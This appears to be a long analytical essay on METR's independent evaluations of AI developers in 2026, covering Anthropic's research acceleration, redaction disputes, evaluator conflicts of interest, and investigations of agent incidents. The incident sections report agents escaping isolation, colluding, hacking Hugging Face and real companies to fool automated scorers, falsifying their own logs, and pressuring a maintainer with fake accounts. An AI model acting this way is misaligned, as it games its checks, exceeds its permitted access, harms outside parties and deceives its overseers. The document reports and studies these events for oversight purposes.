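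The result surprised some people who follow the field closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward after reading METR's report. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They had not seen the redacted evidence, so the change rested largely on their trust in METR's judgment.

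### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company's models can improve faster because of more computing power, more researchers, a lucky discovery or better AI tools. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

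Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures, a doubling of the rate of progress with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, imply a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI. One can get this number by attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. Attributing 80% of the extra progress to AI instead would give 1.8. The difference hardly matters, because METR considered both the doubling and the 80% very uncertain.

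Interviewees gave different explanations for the speedup. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI accounted for the large majority of it, so readers cannot judge how METR weighed these views against the other evidence.

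An earlier case shows that a steeper curve does not prove AI is responsible. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend, but after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". An evaluator with access to those researchers could question them about the cause, but testing the model alone would not reveal that the cause was in question.

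In Anthropic's research, AI was mostly helping people do their work faster. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say how much. His agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the company's data, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's conclusions, because he and METR drew on much of the same information.

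### Why a 12-fold speedup can produce a twofold one

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster they worked with the company's most capable internal model. The average estimate in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's earlier survey, METR (2026) had already objected that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

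The employees estimated how fast they did their own work, whereas METR estimated how fast the company's models were improving. Even if the employees were right, working faster does not necessarily improve models faster. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computing power to run it, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

Cotra uses a simple economic model to show how large the difference can be. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the algorithms that use that power. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra estimates that it must become 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range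 to between two and three to allow for uncertainty about METR's findings.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which gives:

A = √(L × E)

A is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is the amount of research labour, and E is the computing power for experiments. If AI does not change E, L has to increase ninefold for A to triple, because the square root of nine is three. For A to double, L has to increase fourfold.

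Finally, good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore thinks that sustaining the new pace may require making each researcher about 10 times faster. It would be as if researchers lived through ten days for every day outside the company. Giving each researcher nine assistants would not have the same effect, because the assistants would have to coordinate with one another.

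The estimate is close to the employees' average of 12, but neither number is reliable enough for the match to mean much. For example, if labour accounted for 70% of algorithmic progress and computing power for 30%, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labour. The calculation is more useful for showing that a 12-fold personal speedup is compatible with a twofold company speedup.

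Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and every economic model Kwa tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The increase in useful work is smaller if AI writes longer code than people do, or code that needs more correction.

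### What METR had to take on trust

To judge how fast Anthropic was progressing and why, METR needed test scores for a series of models, including unreleased ones, rather than for just one. It also needed information about computing power, staff and the use of AI over time. METR could also look for anything likely to slow the company down, and Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

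Anthropic had produced almost all of these data. METR could check whether different records agreed with one another and with what employees said, which would make a crude deception difficult. But it could not rerun the benchmarks on unreleased models without access to them. If Anthropic had run older models with worse tools or less careful prompting, the results would overstate how much the newer models had improved. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

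The Frontier Risk Report depended on the companies in a similar way. METR could test how well a model worked without written reasoning, but it had no comparable test for whether a company had trained the model's written reasoning to look legible.

Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Partway through the acceleration study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work. The check would have been especially relevant that autumn because Dario Amodei had called, during METR's study, for the industry to slow its work on capabilities (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Figures on computing power would have let METR compare that call with how Anthropic was using its own resources.

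## Outside investigations after AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, and within two weeks Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real organisations. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already listed 44 incidents of agents defying their users' intentions, but now there were victims outside the AI companies, and the victims wanted to know what the agents had done and why.

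Outsiders could establish only part of what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But Hugging Face could see only activity on its own systems, while OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning.

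The reasoning matters because a harmful action does not prove that a model has harmful aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. The remedy also depends on the explanation. Clearer instructions may be enough if an agent attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise, but if it knows the company is real, the developer probably has to change how it trains the model.

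### METR's proposal

On 28 July METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The paper recommends that developers log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. It also wanted them to find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause. If training had rewarded similar behaviour, for example, they would judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with that.

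Outside investigators need different kinds of access to answer different questions. Complete transcripts and interviews with staff can show what happened. To learn whether an agent would go further, investigators have to run the same model in similar situations and vary the details. To find the cause, they need to search the training data for earlier cases. They could also use ablation, which means removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

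METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower initial investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

The day after METR published its proposal, it agreed on a narrower investigation with OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried it out and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They answered seven questions, six of which resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse.

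The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the evidence, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily have missed agents that played other roles. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

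OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

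Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without hacking anyone.

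The attack is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules. The agents knew that it was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

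At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to trick the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out more sophisticated tampering, because it would have been harder to notice.

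### What the investigators could not establish

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just hacked another company, but it meant the investigators could not replay the incident under different conditions. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from other agents. The investigators could not pursue this because the scope of their investigation excluded causes in training.

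The investigators could not read most of the evidence themselves, since many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free model time worth roughly $400,000. These agents made mistakes, and in one case overlooked a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

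OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, and part of a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was longer, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the one-week claim is largely right about the transcripts.

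OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published their 91-page one (Fortune, 2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their job. When Greg Casar, a congressman, asked for the agents' logs, OpenAI referred him to the outside investigation among other material. The Office of Representative Casar called this response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. Without them, Casar could not check the investigators' conclusions.

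### Painter's testimony to the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incident before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said in his opening remarks that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Sam Altman had declined an invitation to appear, so the senators heard about OpenAI's agents from an outside investigator.

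Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, fewer than the "tens of thousands" in the August investigation. He told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter also called for developers to disclose more about incidents and their models' capabilities.

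Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public. There is some reason to think so, because Anthropic found its own incidents that summer only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Incidents that evaluations caused

A cyberattack test with the model's safeguards switched off can endanger other people if the agent reaches the internet. This happened in OpenAI's own testing and in tests that involved outside evaluators.

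Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The private evaluator Irregular had supplied the test environment. Anthropic said internet access was available "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (Security Affairs, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*). In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, so it found a real company online and attacked that instead. According to Anthropic, Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

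Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic began its review in late July. An evaluator can miss a serious incident for months if nobody searches the transcripts for it.

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute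 knew of no resulting harm.

Here the internet access was deliberate. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute listed five possible contributing factors and acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the same basic account of the set-up, with safeguards intentionally off and internet access intentionally on.

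The institute and Anthropic also found fault with the model. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the institute's replays of the scenario, in which Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the explanation that Mythos 5 simply mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

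The institute was investigating its own test and Anthropic was investigating its own model, so each had a reason to blame the other. Anthropic's criticism of its model is more credible because the company could have put more of the blame on the test. The replays also show the value of access to the original model, which METR lacked at OpenAI. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had improved.

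METR also checked its own evaluations. On 31 August, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

### How aviation investigates accidents

After a plane crash in the United States, the law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate. The airline cannot prevent the inquiry or choose its questions. The board can take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders and subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical experts, but the board determines the probable cause. It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal.

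After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided whether outsiders would investigate, which period they would cover and what data they would see. A letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group, had called for a thorough investigation, supported by independent auditors, to inform further US government action. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents, but a report does not by itself start an independent inquiry.

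Congress and the courts can compel a company to produce evidence. A Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry into the breach in September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI later that month, and the company called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Either process could bring out documents that METR did not see. But the court may be able to decide whether OpenAI broke the law without finding out what in the training caused the agents' behaviour.

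OpenAI did not have to respond to recommendations from the METR and Redwood investigators. The agreed scope of their investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident, both of which an aviation investigator would normally consider.

Companies may also share less if they expect investigators' conclusions to hurt them. US law reduces this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. METR cannot offer developers comparable protection. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions on the seven questions.

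## Who decides what gets published

METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate redactions with OpenAI before publishing their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who see a developer's non-public information usually work under a contract that limits what they may disclose. The developer can influence a publication by helping to set the scope of the work, reviewing the text and removing information. In some arrangements, it can also withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything.

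### Scope, approval, redaction and exit

If an evaluator has no chance to make a finding, the developer does not need to suppress it. OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so there was little on that subject to redact. Readers can see such a gap if the evaluator describes the scope, as these investigators did, but they are less likely to notice a question that neither side raised.

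If the developer has a right of approval, the evaluator cannot publish until the developer accepts the text. The developer can then object to the report's conclusions or tone, as well as to the disclosure of secrets. A right to comment is much weaker, because the evaluator can ignore the comments.

A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information. The evaluator can still publish anything based on public sources, but removing enough evidence can leave a conclusion with little visible support. Developers can also keep evidence out of their own risk reports without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on, but it only summarised important non-public evidence, such as the staff survey. METR said in its updated review that it had not assessed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

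A developer with a right of exit can withdraw and refuse to let the evaluator use what it has learned. If the withdrawal is not disclosed, the public never finds out that the company took part.

### How the terms changed

Non-disclosure agreements covered METR's 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, but some results were still published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which also lists past evaluations, includes a report on the two models dated 17 March 2023. The companies had presumably agreed to the report's publication, and could have refused.

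Later, some companies required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The material METR had to leave out could be minor. It removed three things from its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that none of this had affected the conclusions. Such an assurance is much more credible if the evaluator would also have been free to say that the removals did affect them.

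In the early 2026 pilot that led to the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments. The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. It acknowledged that it had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without marking the gaps.

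The companies could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until they approved the use of some of their non-public information. METR had prepared each company's private report by then, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then leave. Companies with weak monitoring have more to lose from publication, so those that stay may look better than the industry as a whole. The report names four participants, and readers cannot tell whether any others joined and then withdrew.

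METR admitted that its wish to keep good relations with the companies had influenced the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions. Changing the contract would not remove this influence as long as METR needs the companies to take part again.

Approval rights continued after the pilot. In June 2026, a month after publishing the Frontier Risk Report, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about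 risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The understanding held for a model that METR did not consider especially dangerous, but it is less clear whether it would hold if METR wanted to publish that a model was too dangerous to release.

METR's description of its approach to risk assessment, dated 14 October 2026, sets out newer terms that allow it to disclose that a developer has made redactions and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted information. The developer can still remove the evidence, but readers can put more trust in a statement that the redactions did not matter, because METR could have told them otherwise.

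The terms have varied with the type of work as well as over time:

| Work | What the developer could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep the findings secret | Publish only with consent |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise non-public information, or leave silently | Publish without approval, and mention redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or block the text | Publish freely only what rested on public information |
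| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Edit METR's summary | Refuse to sign off on the result |
| Acceleration study at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redact narrow categories agreed in advance | Also say whether a redaction was justified |

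### Editing in system cards

Of these arrangements, the one for the Opus 5.5 system card makes the developer's influence hardest to see. METR had to sign off on the summary, so Anthropic could not attribute to METR a statement that METR thought was false. But readers cannot tell what Anthropic changed, because a softened sentence, unlike a removed paragraph, leaves no gap for the evaluator to mark.

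The developer also writes the rest of the card, including the executive summary that condenses the outside findings. An evaluator can approve every word of its own summary and still have little say over the version most people read.

### The redactions of November 2026

METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic was a hard test of the October terms. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. According to METR, the company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

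METR used its right to tell readers about the redactions. It opened the report with a summary of them and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but not what it showed.

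Mowshowitz says the report is missing the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found nothing obvious that would stop research from accelerating further. This is among the most important findings in the report, and readers have to take much of it on trust. Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". METR itself said the public had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

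Anthropic's redactions also matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and other competent researchers might disagree with that interpretation.

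Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case for its conclusions than it could publish. That may be right, since METR found the unpublished evidence more informative. But informative evidence can raise doubts about a result as well as confirm it, and only people who have seen the material can say how much it did either.

The same redaction terms applied to METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which came out on the same day. Anthropic let METR disclose there that the company's private estimate of its speedup was closer to the warning threshold than the public wording suggested. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction right simply to avoid embarrassment, though it does not show that every redaction in the larger study was necessary.

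### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic's Pip White. He asked for the complete METR safety report by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information on its own. White (2026) gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

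In the same letter, White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. White also cited Dario Amodei's principles for AI safety legislation, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. To set such a limit, legislators would need to know how fast this process was already going, and Anthropic had just declined to show them some of the best evidence about its speed.

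Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, Anthropic had not publicly replied.

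White's stated reason for refusing was that other developers would benefit. That is a much stronger reason not to publish the material than not to give a parliamentary committee a confidential copy, because the committee does not develop AI. Anthropic could argue that the committee might leak the material, but White did not make that argument.

Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially when the company and its records are abroad. Mowshowitz instead endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then demand the evidence without first negotiating redactions.

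### Protecting secrets and checking findings

Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. A competitor could use the training data that METR saw to decide which methods to copy and how to allocate its computing power. Anthropic raised a concern about malicious actors when it announced employee-like access, but did not repeat that concern for the November redactions.

People who worry about the pace of AI development have their own reason to accept the redactions. If rapid progress at one company is dangerous, publishing details that speed up the others could increase the danger. Without a right to redact, Anthropic also might not have let METR see the material. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

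The opposing case comes partly from inside METR. Six weeks before the study came out, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. There are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so Cotra thinks it is too early for the public to rely on an evaluator's overall verdict. In Cotra's view, outsiders will generally have to trust that METR is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

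Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders cannot easily tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a lenient one. Cotra also wants scientists outside the industry to help set safety standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. They cannot contribute much without knowing what the companies are doing.

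Cotra's other argument, that AI companies should learn from one another's evidence, seems to conflict directly with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, which was to keep competitors from learning. Cotra notes that companies learn from one another's evidence mainly through public documents, because sharing privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. A developer could serve both aims by publishing how it monitors its agents and keeping its training methods secret. However, some information, such as details of reinforcement learning, could help explain why a model misbehaves and also help a competitor train a better one.

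METR came closer to Cotra's ideal with the Hugging Face investigation, which Cotra worked on. The investigators described their methods, though they did not publish their prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the results about as well as the investigators can. The investigation's report probably differs from the November one largely because of its subject. Records of agents misbehaving embarrass a developer but are of limited use to its competitors, while data on how quickly its next models are improving are very useful to them. If that is the reason, outsiders will usually have the least evidence on the pace of AI research, even when the evaluator has excellent access.

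### Confidential disclosure to a public body

Byrne's second request would let others check METR's conclusions without giving competitors the evidence. METR has proposed something similar for information about unreleased models. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises METR's suggestion that developers could share different amounts with the public, government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also recognised that demanding disclosure could discourage developers from looking for risks.

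A parliamentary committee can question a company in public and draw attention to a refusal, but its members would struggle to interpret ambiguous training data without expert help. The UK AI Security Institute has technical staff and already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. It could study the redacted evidence for the committee and report whether it agreed with METR. The public could then compare METR's judgment with that of a body that did not carry out the study.

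Every additional organisation that holds the material also increases the risk of a leak. METR is used to handling secrets, but it had two security incidents in 2026 that it considered near-misses. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few named people read the report in a supervised room and showing them only the passages METR identified as important to its conclusions.

The committee would also have to agree with Anthropic on what it could say afterwards. If it found the evidence alarming but had promised to reveal nothing, it could not explain its concern to the rest of Parliament or to voters. At a minimum, it would need permission to say whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were justified. Even then, scientists outside government would have no new evidence to analyse. Some proposals would go further and give evaluators a legal right to publish.

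## Money, staff and personal ties

An evaluator that is free to publish may still hold back if it has something to lose by annoying the developer. It may take the developer's money, share its donors, have staff with friends there, or need its cooperation for the next study. These pressures call for different safeguards, because refusing payment, for instance, does not stop staff from going easy on a friend.

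In September 2026 the blogger Gyges argued that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke its authority, and because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, uses models for free and has funding links to Anthropic's investors. METR's own documents confirm several of these facts, but some are much better evidence of a problem than others.

### Free model use

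METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Donors provide most of its income, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it had estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. METR can therefore pay its staff without money from developers such as Anthropic, which pay it no fees that they could withhold.

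But METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. That figure is plausible, since the stolen API key and the Hugging Face investigation alone accounted for about $1 million worth of tokens.

METR can't easily avoid free access to the unreleased models it evaluates, because they aren't for sale. However, it also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably afford to pay for at least some of those tokens.

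METR's main safeguard here is disclosure. It has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which makes it less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on the industry as a whole.

### Donors who have invested in Anthropic

METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. METR does not mention investors in its statement of the rule, and they are Gyges's main concern.

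Gyges's argument centres on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. It also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR appears to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but says that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

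METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, but it ends with "many others", so it does not rule out support from either. METR credits The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, with its first institutional-scale funding. It also names foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts, pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and the UK AI Security Institute. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell from it how much METR depends on any one donor.

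Even if Gyges is right about the $10 million, that is only about a seventh as much as METR's recent commitments. It is also unclear which way such a donor would lean. Shares in Anthropic would give the donor a financial interest in a reassuring report, but someone who gives money to AI safety groups presumably worries about the technology and may want bad news. This objection has the weakest evidence of those Gyges raises.

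### Colleagues, careers and a shared building

Gyges considers personal ties the most serious problem, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside from an audit.

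Careers connect the organisations too. Beth Barnes has sold all the shares she held in OpenAI, her former employer. Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees previously held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Some of this is hard to avoid, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked at the companies or alongside their staff. Future jobs may be a bigger problem than past ones, because a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to make enemies there and doesn't have to disclose that hope.

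METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out its own policy and calls for evaluators to model themselves on larger, well-established industries. But when an evaluator discloses only that "some" staff have ties, readers cannot tell whether those people worked on a particular report. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would cost little compared with METR's budget and could establish how many of the people who assess Anthropic have close ties to it.

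Embedded work will probably create new ties, because METR's six researchers at Anthropic will have daily contact with the people whose work they assess. American bank regulators rotate examiners between banks partly to keep them from growing too close to the staff.

### The next invitation

METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced the Frontier Risk Report, including its decision to leave out some unflattering claims. The omissions may have been minor, because METR dropped only claims that were both weakly supported and of little relevance. They would still bias the report if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak. Several such omissions can make a company look better than it is, even when every sentence in the report is true.

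METR's choice not to compare the companies probably weakened its influence more. METR cannot order a company to do anything, but a company with poor monitoring has a strong reason to improve it if customers can see that its competitors do better.

A reader commented below METR's summary of the report: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably true of most evaluators, but METR has some bargaining power. Anthropic publicly promised to give outsiders access, and ending the arrangement soon after a critical report would attract suspicion. METR could also keep testing public models without anyone's permission, though it would lose access to the internal ones.

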